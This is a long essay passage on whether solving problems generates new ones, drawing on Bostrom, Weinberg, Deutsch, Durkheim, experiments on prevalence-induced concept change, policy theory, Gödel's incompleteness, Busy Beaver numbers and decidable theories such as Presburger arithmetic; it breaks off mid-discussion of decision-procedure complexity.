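In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers the end of practical problems as well as scientific ones. He imagines a civilization at technological maturity, able to control nature about as well as the laws of physics permit. Because people with such technology might still fight over what they had, his "solved world" also requires that they govern themselves well. Machines then do everything more effectively than people, including tasks that people now do outside work. People no longer need to exercise to stay healthy, or to study, since a machine could alter their brains to supply the knowledge.

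Bostrom thinks much would still be worth doing or having. People could enjoy themselves, have rich experiences, and do things for their own sake, such as playing music. They could also set themselves artificial goals, as mountaineers do when they climb a peak instead of taking a helicopter. Some purposes would come from other people. If a woman wants her friend to speak at her wedding, a machine cannot take the friend's place, even if it would give a better speech.

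Discovery is harder to replace. Bostrom suggests that the most interesting truths may be few, and that a civilization can discover each of them for the first time only once. Nobody will again be the first to understand natural selection. Later scientists may learn vastly more facts, but if those facts are narrower, the total interest of new discoveries could fall while knowledge grows. This argument extends Feynman's comparison with the discovery of America to all of science, and it depends on the same assumption, that the deepest truths are limited in number. Students and other newcomers can still find old truths exciting, but most of them would not be adding to what humanity knows.

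Even if every step of this argument is right, the solved world may still contain a problem caused by solving the others. Bostrom's main question is what people should do when nothing needs their effort. A farmer who had to feed a family did not face that question, but people in the solved world do, because their technology succeeded. Bostrom lists the purposes that would remain to try to show that this problem can be solved. The solved world is therefore free of problems only if his answer works for the people who live there and their chosen goals do not count as problems themselves.

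### What a final theory would leave open

Weinberg thought a final theory would end only the search for principles that cannot be explained by deeper ones. He disliked the phrase "theory of everything" because a final theory would not explain consciousness or the weather. Physicists would still have to understand turbulence and superconductivity, the loss of all electrical resistance in some materials. Biologists would still have to find out how the brain stores memories and how the genetic mechanism began.

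Penicillin shows how much can remain unexplained after the basic laws are known. The laws that govern the electrons in a bacterium's wall have been known for about a century, but microbiologists still disagree about why the drug makes the cell burst. They would learn nothing of practical use from a final theory of physics. They need experiments on bacteria, because calculating the answer from the laws is hopeless and because the wall's structure depends on accidents of evolution.

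Questions about values would stay open for a different reason. Weinberg told Horgan in 1995 that science can show what the consequences of our actions are but not what consequences we ought to wish for, and he called this distinction absolute. A complete physics could be used to predict where a missile will land, but not to decide whether the state that fired it was defending itself, since that depends on what the rule on self-defense means and what it ought to protect. Deutsch doesn't accept so sharp a separation, because he thinks people can discover moral truths by conjecture and criticism, but he doesn't think they would get them from a final theory of physics.

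So the dispute is only about whether every answer to a fundamental question raises another fundamental question. Weinberg denies this, but he accepts that answers will go on raising other questions. A final theory would probably raise many, including how to calculate anything from it.

### Horgan against Deutsch

When Horgan asked Deutsch whether he believed in Weinberg's final theory, Deutsch guessed that deeper theories will always reveal deeper problems. He added that "deeper" need not mean smaller constituents. Weinberg's chain runs from large things to small ones, but even if there were a smallest constituent, physicists might still find a deeper theory of some other kind.

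Naval (2023), in *David Deutsch*, records two further reasons. First, there is no limit to the size of the errors people can make. If there were, a long enough run of mistakes would guarantee that the next idea was true, and nobody has found such a rule. Second, Deutsch grants that we cannot rule out inquiry running into a "brick wall", but he says that anyone who predicts one without explaining why it should be there is arguing like someone who believes in the supernatural. They could equally well predict that the world will end on Tuesday, and could not explain why it should not end on Wednesday.

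He supports his expectation with the history of gravity. Kepler's theory did not explain why the planets move in ellipses, but Newton's did. Newton's theory in turn implied that gravity acts instantly across any distance, which people found puzzling long before Einstein's theory solved the problem. In each case the successful theory contained the problem that led to its replacement.

Horgan replied to Deutsch's book in *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?* (Scientific American, 2011). He argues that humans evolved to reproduce and have no particular talent for understanding black holes. He cites the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who compared us with chimpanzees, which cannot understand quantum theory. Horgan thinks we have already reached the limit of our understanding, because physicists accept quantum mechanics for its predictions and not because it makes sense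 to them. Deutsch says it does make sense if every possible path of a particle is real in some universe, but Horgan objects that hardly any other physicists find this convincing. Horgan predicts that further progress will leave us more confused.

Horgan does give a reason to expect a limit to inquiry, namely that natural selection shaped our brains. But by the same reasoning, we would have expected people never to discover quantum mechanics, and they did. Unlike chimpanzees, people can use writing, mathematics and computers to extend what their brains can manage. There may still be a limit, but the origin of our brains tells us little about where it lies. The lack of agreement about what quantum mechanics means is better evidence for Horgan, though it might equally be one of the deeper problems that Deutsch expects.

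Deutsch's argument also has a gap. The possibility of large errors, like Popper's fallibilism, means we can't be certain that a theory is final, but a theory could still be final. Newton's theory replaced Kepler's, and Einstein's replaced Newton's, but two replacements don't show that others will always follow. Deutsch, like Weinberg, offers only a guess about the future.

### What each side would count as evidence

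Weinberg's standard is fairly definite. If a theory gave the measured masses of the particles and strengths of the forces, he told Horgan, "you would say, 'That's it'". Nobody would need to see the strings, just as chemists accepted atoms before anyone could make pictures of them. He did not ask for certainty, and he thought the search for it had poisoned the philosophy of science.

Deutsch could accept all of the theory's successes and still not consider it final. Newton's theory passed every test for well over a century before astronomers noticed a slight error in its prediction of Mercury's motion, and Feynman remarks that correcting this error took a completely different theory. Deutsch would want a good explanation of why no deeper theory is possible. Weinberg's rigidity is at least a candidate, since it would explain why small changes could not improve the theory, but it would not rule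 out replacing the theory entirely.

The best present measurements don't help much. Peebles reports that the standard model's prediction for the electron's magnetism agrees with experiment to about one part in a trillion. For the muon, a heavier relative of the electron, he gives figures from 2024 in which prediction and measurement differ by about two parts in a million, several times the stated uncertainty, and says this might point to an undiscovered field. Theorists revised the prediction in 2025 and the disagreement largely disappeared. If it had survived, it would have been the kind of new problem that Deutsch expects. Physicists know the theory is incomplete, because it omits gravity, but they now have fewer clues about how to complete it.

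In 2002 Horgan put his view to a public test by betting the physicist Michio Kaku that by 2020 nobody would win a Nobel Prize for string theory or any other unified theory of all the forces. Horgan won the bet. A prize would have been strong evidence against him, but we would also expect eighteen years without one if Weinberg's final theory is a long way off, or if, as Deutsch thinks, physicists are still near the beginning.

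## The view that the pattern comes from human minds and institutions

Weinberg and Deutsch disagree about how much is left to discover. Other writers attribute the steady supply of problems to the people who find them. As conditions improve, people may start to object to things they used to overlook, and organizations that have beaten one evil may look for another. People could then complain roughly as much as before, however much their society had improved.

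### Durkheim's saints and Tocqueville's equals

The best-known version of this view comes from the French sociologist Émile Durkheim, in *Rules of Sociological Method* (1895). He imagines a community of saints in a perfect monastery. Nobody there steals or kills, but faults that most people would hardly notice cause as much scandal as crimes do elsewhere. If the saints have the power to punish, they will treat these faults as crimes.

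Durkheim defines a crime as an act that offends strong feelings shared by the whole community, and he uses theft to explain how what counts as a crime changes. Theft and dishonest dealing both offend people's respect for property, but dishonest dealing offends it less, so most societies punish thieves and only disapprove of cheats. Theft can disappear only if this respect grows strong enough to restrain the people most inclined to steal. They absorb it from those around them, so it has to grow throughout the community. But people who respect property that strongly will no longer tolerate dishonest dealing and will start to punish it. Durkheim thought something similar had already happened with violence. As respect for individual dignity grew, violent attacks became rarer, and insults and slander became crimes.

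The argument works only if crime falls for the reason Durkheim gives. If car thefts fall because manufacturers fit better locks, nobody has to feel more strongly about property, and no smaller offence needs to take theft's place. Durkheim adds that a rule seems to deserve more respect when everybody obeys it, so the absence of crime would itself strengthen people's feelings about the rule, but he only asserts this.

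Durkheim also argues that a society without crime is impossible, because people differ in heredity, surroundings and influences, and some will always stray further from the norm than others. This shows that every community has a worst-behaved member, but not that the others will punish that person. A community that punished the worst 5 percent of acts would always have crime, whereas one with a fixed list of offences could have none. The list can also get shorter. Durkheim himself points out that offences against religion, etiquette and tradition made up almost all of the penal law of past societies and have vanished from modern codes.

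Half a century earlier, Alexis de Tocqueville had similarly observed in *Democracy in America* (1840) that people hate privileges more as those privileges become fewer and smaller. He thought that even a great inequality does not stand out where everyone's condition is unequal, but that the slightest difference offends people who are nearly equal. P2P Foundation's *Tocqueville's Principle on the Relation between Equality and Inequality* reproduces a passage in which he adds that even complete levelling would leave differences of intelligence, so people could never satisfy the desire for equality. He also thought that democracy encourages envy because it offers everyone the means to rise to the level of others, and these means keep disappointing them.

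Durkheim's saints judge small faults harshly because they feel more strongly than other people. Tocqueville's citizens may feel no more strongly about fairness than their grandparents did, and object to small differences only because the large ones have gone. Tocqueville's explanation is easier to test because it implies that judgements will shift even when nobody has come to care more about the matter, so a test can use a question as neutral as whether a dot is blue.

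### Blue dots, threatening faces and unethical research

*Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) reports seven experiments whose analysis included 342 Harvard students. In the first, 21 students each saw 1,000 dots in shades from very purple to very blue, one at a time for half a second, and pressed a key for "blue" or "not blue" after each. For one group, half the dots came from the blue half of the scale throughout. For the other, that share was 50 percent for the first 200 dots, then fell in steps to 40, 28 and 16 percent, and was 6 percent from the 351st dot on.

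The first group judged the dots the same way at the end as at the beginning. The second group came to call some dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. Levari and colleagues report the size of this shift as curves and statistical coefficients, not as a single percentage. The coefficient measures how much more the link between a dot's colour and the students' answers changed over time in the second group than in the first, so zero would mean no difference. In the first experiment it was 12.5, with a margin of error from about 9 to 16. This is strong evidence that the shift is real, but the coefficient is hard to convert into a number of dots.

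The researchers then tried to prevent the shift. In the second experiment they told students beforehand that blue dots would become less common, but the shift still appeared. In the third, with 91 students, they asked some to judge the same dot the same way each time, and gave others the same instruction and offered them $10 if they were among the five most consistent. Among students who saw fewer blue dots, the coefficient was 22 with no instruction, 28 with the instruction, and 15 with the instruction and the chance of money. The instruction alone didn't help, but adding the money made the coefficient about 30 percent smaller than with no instruction. This suggests that people have some control over the shift, and a larger prize might have reduced it further.

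A sudden fall in the number of blue dots had the same effect as a gradual one. When the researchers raised the share of blue dots from 6 to 50 percent, the students' idea of blue narrowed.

The last two experiments moved from colours to social judgements. In one, 48 students looked at 800 computer-generated faces, ranging from not very threatening to very threatening, and judged whether each person was a threat. When threatening faces became rare, students began to judge milder faces as threats. In the other, 84 students played members of an ethics committee and accepted or rejected 240 short research proposals, some of them ethically ambiguous. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant, tell them it relieves itching, and record what happens when it causes itching. For some students, the share of clearly unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4 percent, and they then rejected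 more of the ambiguous ones.

Levari and colleagues suggest that people who set out to reduce a social problem may not notice when they succeed. Suppose an inspector finds 100 serious violations and 300 minor ones in a year, and counts only the serious ones. Some years later there are, by the original standard, 10 serious violations and still 300 minor ones, but the inspector now regards a third of the minor ones as serious. The count has risen to 110, although the violations it originally covered have fallen by 90 percent. The researchers think this may be one reason most people believe the world is getting worse despite large falls in poverty, illiteracy and violence.

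### Why the shift happens and when it does not

Reuell, in *The Problem with Solving Problems* (2018), quotes one of the researchers as saying that awareness of the effect is not enough to prevent it and that nobody yet knew what would. Four years later Levari had an answer, which he put in the title of a paper, *Range-frequency effects can explain and eliminate prevalence-induced concept change*. It relies on a theory by the psychologist Allen Parducci, which holds that people judge an item partly by its position between the lowest and highest items they have seen and partly by its rank among them. If both count equally, the judgement *J* is

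*J* = (*R* + *F*) / 2

where *R* is the item's position in the range, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top, and *F* is the share of items that rank below it.

Suppose research proposals score anywhere from 0 for harmless to 100 for appalling, spread evenly, and a reviewer rejects any proposal for which *J* is above 0.5. A proposal that scores 45 has an *R* and an *F* of 0.45, so *J* is also 0.45 and the reviewer accepts it. Now suppose that only 6 percent of proposals score above 50 and the rest are spread evenly below 50. *R* is still 0.45, but about 85 percent of proposals score lower than this one, so *J* rises to about 0.65 and the reviewer rejects it. If the few bad proposals then become much worse, with scores of up to 300, *R* falls to 0.15 and *J* to just under 0.5, so the reviewer accepts the proposal again.

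*Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* (Albrecht and Spektor, 2025) reports that in Levari's second set of experiments, the shift shrank or disappeared when he widened the range of the rare category as it became rarer. This makes the shift less inevitable than Tocqueville thought, because it depends on whether people still see or hear about the worst cases. If murders become rare but newspapers report each one, small offences should still look small. If murders vanish, as in Durkheim's monastery, the range also narrows, and the shift should be larger. This prediction goes well beyond what a laboratory task can confirm.

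*The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation*, a 2025 conference abstract, describes two experiments that replicated the result for colours. Parducci's theory predicted the size and timing of the shift, but so did another model, in which people keep adjusting a cut-off between categories. In a further task, participants rated how similar colours were without saying which were blue, and their ratings still depended on which colours were common. The shift therefore doesn't seem to be only a change in how people use the word "blue".

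Evidence from social judgements is more mixed. *New research suggests a basic cognitive mechanism underlies the normalization of thin female bodies* (Dolan, 2022) describes a study in which young women who saw mostly thin bodies changed their idea of a normal weight. In *Report #11*, Svoboda and Metskas (2024) criticize the study for not discussing what two non-significant results meant for its claims. Albrecht and Spektor add that researchers have found the shift for women's bodies but not for men's. A purely automatic response to frequency should affect both, so what people have learned about women's bodies probably matters too.

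People do not always widen a concept when its clear cases become rare, and sometimes they narrow it. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) point out that in studies of visual search, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, because they become less willing to call an ambiguous item a target. A guard who hardly ever sees a knife in a suitcase may overlook the next one. Albrecht and Spektor found the same tendency in a simple neural network, which put ambiguous items into whichever category had become common.

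### Concept creep

In 2016 the psychologist Nick Haslam coined the term "concept creep" for the way psychologists' ideas of harm had widened. His examples, as Levari and colleagues list them, include abuse, bullying, mental disorder, trauma, addiction and prejudice. Haslam distinguished between extending a concept to new kinds of case and extending it to milder ones. Researchers on bullying, for instance, first studied repeated aggression among schoolchildren. Applying the word to office colleagues extends it to a new kind of case, and applying it to a single unkind remark extends it to a milder one. Levari and colleagues also note that Webster's defined aggression in 1960 as "an unprovoked attack or invasion", whereas people may now use the word for failing to make enough eye contact.

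Haslam attributed the widening mainly to a growing sensitivity to harm, which is close to Durkheim's explanation. The dot experiments suggest that it could also happen without any change in sensitivity, if clear cases become rarer. Both may contribute, but rarity can explain the widening only of concepts whose clear cases have declined, and it is not obvious that clear cases of addiction have.

Speerforck, Jürgensen and colleagues (2024), in *‘Concept creep’ in perceptions of mental illness*, tested how the rarity of clear cases affects judgments of mental illness, one of Haslam's examples. They asked 138 students whether each of 240 statements described part of a mental illness. Some statements described clear cases, such as a person who can't tell whether things are real or in their mind, and others described ambiguous ones, such as a person who has few social contacts and tends to withdraw.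 When clear cases became rare, students were more likely to see illness in the remaining statements, particularly the ambiguous ones.

The effect was small, and the experiment had only about a 65 percent chance of detecting an effect of that size, so the result needs replication. The students also made all their judgements in one sitting, whereas the public's idea of mental illness changes over decades. Even so, the result might help explain why depression has not become correspondingly less common as more people receive effective treatment. If people now count milder symptoms as depression, the total number of cases could stay high while severe cases fall.

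Speerforck and colleagues suggest that a wider concept may help people in distress to seek treatment and may reduce stigma, but may also turn ordinary unhappiness into a medical condition and make people with severe illness seem more different from everyone else. They speculate that more public discussion of severe symptoms, such as those of psychosis, would slow the widening. Range-frequency theory would predict this, because such discussion keeps the extreme end of the range in view.

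### Attention, organizations and policy

Even if people's standards never changed, institutions could keep the supply of problems steady. Hilgartner and Bosk (1988), in *The Rise and Fall of Social Problems*, treat public attention as a scarce resource. They use the term "carrying capacities" for limits such as the number of columns in a newspaper or the number of days a legislature has for hearings. Campaigners compete for this limited space, and because editors and politicians also want drama, the problems that fill it come in waves.

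*Celebrity status*, a blog post, quotes Geels and Penna's (2015) summary of Hilgartner and Bosk's model, which divides problems into three levels by how much attention they get. A few get a lot. More get some, because professionals, activists and interest groups work to keep attention on them. Most remain on the margins.

A front page with room for six stories carries six in good years and bad, so the public may seem to face about the same number of problems whatever happens. But space opens up when readers lose interest as well as when somebody solves a problem, and the story that fills it is often about something that has been going on for years. When a solution makes room for such a story, it exposes the problem but doesn't cause it.

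The American charity March of Dimes, for example, began as a campaign against polio, and after a vaccine arrived in the 1950s it turned to birth defects instead of closing down. A charity with staff, donors and experience has obvious reasons to find a new purpose. But its interest in surviving did not make the new purpose less worthwhile, since children with birth defects had needed help all along.

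In *The Art and Craft of Policy Analysis* (1979, reissued in 2018), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky describes one way in which institutions do create problems. His chapter "Policy as Its Own Cause" proposes a "Law of Large Solutions", according to which the more people a solution affects and the more "policy space" (the area that government programmes cover) it takes up, the harder it is to find one that won't become its own worst problem. The difficulty grows when many large programmes already crowd that space.

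A housing benefit introduced in a country with no other benefits affects tenants and landlords, and officials can watch the results. If the country already has a tax credit, a pension supplement and a childcare subsidy, the new benefit may push some families over the income limit for one of them. Officials then need another rule to protect those families, and that rule may interfere with something else. The number of possible interactions grows faster than the number of programmes.

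In his introduction to the 2018 edition, B. Guy Peters gives two further examples. A new road often leaves congestion about as bad as before, because it makes room for more cars. In health care, further gains cost more as people get healthier, so a successful policy can look like a failure. Neither is clearly a new problem, because the congestion is the old problem returning and people always wanted the extra month of life that has become so expensive.

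The families who lose a benefit do have a new problem that does not depend on anybody's standards or attention. It is a side effect of how governments build up programmes, and a simpler system might avoid it. Wildavsky's law is also about difficulty, since it says that good large solutions are hard to find, not that none exist.

### When a new standard is right

Human minds and institutions cannot explain every new problem. Penicillin would lead to resistant bacteria even if doctors never changed a standard or lobbied for a budget. Standards and competition for attention also didn't create the reactive ring in its molecule, which gave chemists something to ask about. People's interests help decide which questions become problems, because someone must have a reason to answer them, but they don't decide which questions an answer makes it possible to ask.

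The dispute over self-defence came partly from the ban on war, which raised the legal question, and partly from governments' interests, which then led them to stretch the term. No government had to become more sensitive to small attacks for this to happen. Campaigners may have a similar motive for applying the word "slavery" more widely since abolition, because it has such moral force.

Even where standards do shift, the new standard may be correct. FlatWorld's *What Is a Social Problem?* describes a disagreement among sociologists about whether rape and sexual assault were a social problem before the 1970s. Some say they were not yet one, because society as a whole paid them little attention. But if a problem is a state of affairs that someone has reason to change, they certainly were a problem, since the victims had every reason to want change. In the 1970s, many more people came to recognize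 the problem.

The research proposals might provide a case like this, but the dots cannot, because there is no exact shade at which purple becomes blue. If students accepted one deceptive study early on and later rejected another that was just as bad, at least one of their decisions was probably wrong, but we cannot tell which from the experiment. Levari and colleagues measured how ethical each proposal was by paying people online to rate it, and on average these raters leaned towards allowing the ambiguous ones. The students who became stricter may still have been right about the proposal involving a plant that causes itching.

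It can also be sensible to change a standard without a new discovery. Levari and colleagues remark that a shopper who finds few yellow bananas should count speckled ones as ripe, though a police officer who sees little violence should not count jaywalking as assault. Hospitals that have brought cholera under control likewise have good reason to spend more time on pressure ulcers, which were always worth preventing, because their staff now have that time.

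The experiment in which blue dots became more common suggests a way to tell a shift in judgement from a discovery. People who condemn something only because worse things have become rare should stop condemning it when the worse things return, but people who condemn it for what it does to its victims would have no reason to stop. The test is imperfect because people in wartime often tolerate wrongs that they still have good reason to condemn, but we can also ask what their reasons are. The stricter attitude to hospital infections that Vincent and Amalberti describe does well on this test because it rests largely on knowledge of how infections spread, which would still be true if cholera came back to the wards.

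## What logic and mathematics prove

People's standards and institutions influence which questions they take up, but not whether a subject has any unanswered questions left. Logicians have proved that some parts of mathematics can never run out of questions and that others can.

### The island and its shore

The physicist John Wheeler compared knowledge to an island in a sea of ignorance, and said that the shore of our ignorance grows as the island does. The shore stands for the questions people can ask but cannot yet answer.

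Suppose the sea is an endless flat plane and the island is a circle of radius *r*. Its area is π*r*² and its coast is 2π*r* long, so doubling the radius quadruples the land but only doubles the coast. The number of open questions has grown, as Wheeler said, but there are half as many for each thing known. In Rescher's invented figures, too, more questions are open but they make up a smaller share of the total.

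Now suppose the sea covers a sphere of radius *R*. The island's coast is 2π*R* sin θ long, where θ is the angle at the centre of the sphere between the middle of the island and its coast. The coast grows until θ reaches 90 degrees, when the island covers half the sphere, and then shrinks to nothing. If the island covers a share *f* of the surface, its coast is 4π*R*√(*f*(1 − *f*)) long. The coast is 60 percent of its greatest length when people know either 10 or 90 percent of what there is to know, and still about a fifth when they know 99 percent.

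A small island on a large sphere looks almost the same as an island on a plane. We would therefore expect the number of open questions to grow early on in either case, so we can't tell from that growth which case we are in.

Real islands also have inlets, and filling one in can shorten the coast. A square island ten kilometres across, with an inlet one kilometre wide and five long, has 95 square kilometres of land and 50 kilometres of coast. Filling in the inlet increases the land to 100 square kilometres and shortens the coast to 40 kilometres. The quark theory did something like this when it explained several dozen puzzling particles at once. So even on an endless plane, an advance can leave fewer questions than before. The coast of an island of area *A* can't be shorter than 2√(π*A*), so it must get longer in the long run as the island keeps growing, though it can shrink at some steps.

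The picture therefore cannot settle the question unless we already know whether what can be known is finite, and people disagree about that. It also leaves out the possibility that one method could answer infinitely many questions. Whether such a method exists depends on the subject.

### Gödel's theorem and its repetition

A mathematical theory starts from axioms, statements that mathematicians accept without proof. The theory is complete if they can prove or disprove every statement in its language from the axioms. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel published his first incompleteness theorem, which shows that a theory cannot be complete if it is free of contradiction, includes a modest amount of arithmetic with whole numbers, and has axioms that a computer could list.

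An online proof, *godel second incompleteness theorem by turing machines*, uses a theory, *T*, and a computer program, *M*. The program goes through every possible string of symbols and checks whether it is a proof, from the axioms of *T*, that *M* will never stop. If it finds such a proof, it stops.

If there is a proof from the axioms of *T* that *M* never stops, *M* will eventually find it and stop, so the axioms will have led to a falsehood. So if *T* proves only truths, no such proof exists and *M* will run for ever. The statement "*M* never stops" is therefore true, but nobody can prove it from the axioms of *T*. Nobody can prove its denial from them either, because the denial is false.

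Hawking (2002) explains in *Godel and the End of Physics* that Gödel gave every formula its own number, which turned claims such as "these formulas prove that one" into claims about whole numbers. A theory with enough arithmetic can therefore express statements about its own proofs.

Adding "*M* never stops" as a new axiom settles that statement but leaves another undecided. Call the enlarged theory *T*₁. We can write a program *M*₁ that looks for a proof from the axioms of *T*₁ that *M*₁ will never stop, and the same reasoning shows that "*M*₁ never stops" is true but has no proof in *T*₁. Adding that statement gives *T*₂, which has an undecided statement of its own, and so on. Even adding all of these axioms at once leaves a statement undecided, because a computer could still list the axioms, and so we could write another such program.

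In *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1939), Alan Turing studied what happens when logicians keep adding axioms to a system. He found that every true statement of the form "this program never stops" can be proved by some way of continuing just past the first infinite series of additions. But choosing the right way amounts to already knowing that the statement is true, so mathematicians can't use the procedure to find out whether it is.

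Gödel's theorem does not show that solving problems always creates new ones, though it looks like the strongest evidence for that claim. Proving from *T* that 17 is a prime number answers a question but leaves the statement "*M* never stops" as undecided as before. Only a new axiom brings a new undecided statement. Even that statement could have been considered earlier, since anyone could have written the program *M*₁ before adopting the axiom, but they had less reason to be interested in it. Gödel's theorem shows that some questions will always be left, which is closer to Deutsch's claim that there will always be problems.

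The new questions are also easy. If we trust the axioms of *T* to yield only truths, we can conclude from the argument above that *M* never stops. In *Inexhaustibility* (2004), the logician Torkel Franzén describes mathematical knowledge as inexhaustible in the sense that accepting some axioms gives us a reason to accept more than we can prove from them. But if we can answer every new question as soon as it arises, unsolved problems do not accumulate.

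Some undecidable statements are less artificial. FrenzyMath's *A Formalization at Large* (2026) describes the Laver function, which can be defined in a few lines of code. Its first four values are 0, 1, 2 and 4, and the next is too large for any computer to store. Renrui Qi proved that Peano arithmetic, the usual set of axioms for whole-number arithmetic, cannot prove that the function has a value for every whole number. Qi's proof assumes a very strong additional axiom about infinite sets.

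### Busy Beaver numbers

In 1962 the mathematician Tibor Radó devised a source of much harder questions that uses Turing machines, which are very simple imaginary computers. A Turing machine has a tape of cells, each containing 0 or 1, and a small number of internal states. Given the current state and the symbol in the current cell, a table gives the symbol to write, whether to move one cell left or right, and the next state. If the table has no entry for that combination, the machine halts.

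Some Turing machines with *n* states halt when started on a tape full of zeros, and others run for ever. The Busy Beaver number BB(*n*) is the largest number of steps that any of the halting ones takes. BB(1) is 1, because a machine with one state either halts on its first step or moves in the same direction for ever, reading only zeros. BB(2) is 6, BB(3) is 21 and BB(4) is 107.

The Busy Beaver number BB(*n*) is the largest number of steps that a Turing machine with *n* states can take before halting, if it starts on a blank tape. No computer program can calculate BB(*n*) for every *n*. If one could, we could run any machine with *n* states for BB(*n*) steps, and if it was still going, we would know that it would never halt. We could then tell for every machine whether it halts, and Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this. Each Busy Beaver number is a whole number, but finding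 all of them would take endless new ideas.

*Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) proves that BB(5) is 47,176,870. Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after that many steps in 1989, and the hard part was showing that no other five-state machine halts later. There are about 16.7 trillion tables with five states. Most differ only in the names of the states or in entries that the machine never uses, and leaving out the duplicates reduces the number to 181,385,789.

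Hundreds of people took part in the work through a website, and most had no academic post. They wrote programs to sort the machines. Most of these programs try to show that a machine never halts by finding a set of situations that includes the starting one, contains no halting one, and gives the machine no way out. The programs could not settle thirteen machines, which needed proofs of their own. One of them starts repeating a pattern only after more than 5 × 10⁵¹ steps.

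In 1963 Radó called even BB(4) hopeless. Allen Brady later proved its value, but in 1990 he predicted that nobody would ever prove the value of BB(5). In the spring of 2024, a contributor known as mxdys released a complete proof of that value, which a computer had checked line by line.

The same contributor, mxdys, soon met a harder obstacle, reporting in June 2024 the odd behaviour of a six-state machine now called Antihydra. Another contributor worked out its rule, which BusyBeaverWiki's *Antihydra* explains. The sequence starts at 8, and each number is increased by half of itself, rounded down, to get the next, giving 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90 and so on. A score starts at 0 and goes up by 2 for each even number in the sequence and down by 1 for each odd one. The machine halts only if the score ever falls to −1.

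After the first six numbers the score is 9. If odd and even numbers turned up at random, like heads and tails, the score would rise by half a point per step on average. Contributors have followed the sequence for about 275 billion steps, by which time the score was above 137 billion. If the rest of the sequence were random, the chance of the score ever falling to −1 from there would be a decimal with more than 28 billion zeros before its first nonzero digit. But the sequence comes from a fixed rule, and nobody has proved that it will keep behaving like coin tosses.

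Antihydra resembles the Collatz conjecture. Take any positive whole number, halve it if it is even, and otherwise triple it and add one. The conjecture is that repeating this always leads to 1. It is still open, although a manuscript by Lech Mazur on the website ProofAtlas proves that at least a fixed fraction of starting numbers reach 1 quickly. Proving the value of BB(6) would also settle whether Antihydra halts, so BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* concludes that finding the value requires solving a Collatz-like problem. The six-state record is already too large for direct simulation, and Quanta Magazine's *Busy Beaver Hunters Reach Numbers That Overwhelm Ordinary Math* (2025) reports that nobody could physically write out the numbers involved in standard notation.

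Solving BB(5) exposed the problem of BB(6) and gave people a reason to care about it, but did not create it. Anyone could have asked about BB(6) in 1962, and according to Blanchard and colleagues, mathematicians had studied Antihydra's number rule before anyone found the machine. The same is true of a question that BB(5) leaves open, whether some five-state machine can imitate every other Turing machine if it starts from a suitable tape.

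For any one *n*, moreover, the number of machines is fixed, so the list of undecided ones can only get shorter. In 2025 Blanchard and colleagues counted about 1,214 undecided machines with six states. By the end of September 2026 there were 797, and BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026), a monthly bulletin, gives much of the credit to AI. The bulletin also mentions a machine with 120 states, which Joseph Shunia designed to halt only if the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, is false. A proof of the hypothesis would therefore also prove that Shunia's machine runs for ever, settling one case of BB(120) without adding new ones.

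Gödel's theorem guarantees that no single set of axioms will ever be enough to prove every value of BB(*n*). BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* explains how to find a limit for Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, whose axioms are enough to derive almost all ordinary mathematics. One builds a machine that goes through every possible proof from the axioms and halts if it finds a proof that 0 = 1. If the axioms are free of contradiction, the machine never halts. If mathematicians could prove the value of BB(*n*) from the axioms, where *n* is the number of states in this machine, they could also prove that it never halts, and therefore that the axioms are free of contradiction. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out proving this from the axioms themselves, unless they contain a contradiction.

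In *The 8000th Busy Beaver number eludes ZF set theory* (2016), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson announced that Adam Yedidia, a student, had built a machine of this kind with 7,918 states. By October 2026 others had cut the number to 215. So the axioms of set theory can determine BB(5) but not BB(215), and Aaronson has conjectured that they already fail by BB(20). If mathematicians learned the value of BB(215) and adopted it as an axiom, they could prove that set theory is free of contradiction. But there would be a larger *n* for which the enlarged theory could not determine BB(*n*).

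### Subjects that mathematicians have closed

Other theories are complete, including some that cover infinitely many statements. In 1929 Mojżesz Presburger studied arithmetic with addition but no multiplication. In this language we can say that every whole number is even or odd, or that three-cent and five-cent stamps can make up any amount from eight cents upwards. Presburger proved that his axioms settle every statement in this language and gave a procedure for working out whether each one is true.

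The procedure removes the variables one at a time. The statement "there is a number *y* such that *y* + *y* = *x*" becomes "*x* is divisible by 2", which no longer mentions *y*. When no variables are left, the statement only compares particular numbers, and anyone can check it. Gödel's theorem does not apply because it depends on statements about proofs, and with addition alone we cannot write those statements or even define a prime number.

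Tarski found a similar procedure for the real numbers, which include fractions and numbers such as √2 and π. This theory has multiplication as well as addition. For example, the procedure can replace the question of whether *x*² + *bx* + *c* = 0 has a solution with the question of whether *b*² is at least 4*c*, which doesn't involve *x*. With coordinates for points, the procedure also covers a large part of school geometry. The real numbers are easier than the whole numbers, even though they include them, because we cannot pick out the whole numbers in Tarski's language. We therefore cannot use it to number formulas or to describe a program step by step.

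These are closed subjects, and they show that Kant was right about some of mathematics. They also show something the island picture leaves out, which is that one procedure can answer every question in an endless subject. Presburger's procedure can answer any question in the language of the theory, though a person applying it to one statement after another would never finish.

Brute calculation can settle finite subjects, at least in part. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues at the University of Alberta showed that checkers ends in a draw if both players play perfectly. The game has about 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions. They worked out the result of every position with ten pieces or fewer, about 39 trillion of them, and then searched forward from the start of the game until they had shown that neither side can force a win. Computers had been working on the problem, with interruptions,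 since 1989. The proof did not require evaluating every position, so many still have no known result. Those questions existed before the proof, and a large enough computer could answer them all.

### Questions about a closed subject

A subject can be closed and still raise questions about itself. Once Presburger had a procedure, it made sense to ask how long any such procedure must take. Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin answered in 1974 that, whatever the procedure, some statements with *n* symbols take at least

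2^(2^(*cn*))

steps, where *c* is a fixed positive number. If *cn* is 5, this is about four billion steps. If *cn* is 6, it is about eighteen billion billion, and if *cn* is 10 it has more than 300 digits.

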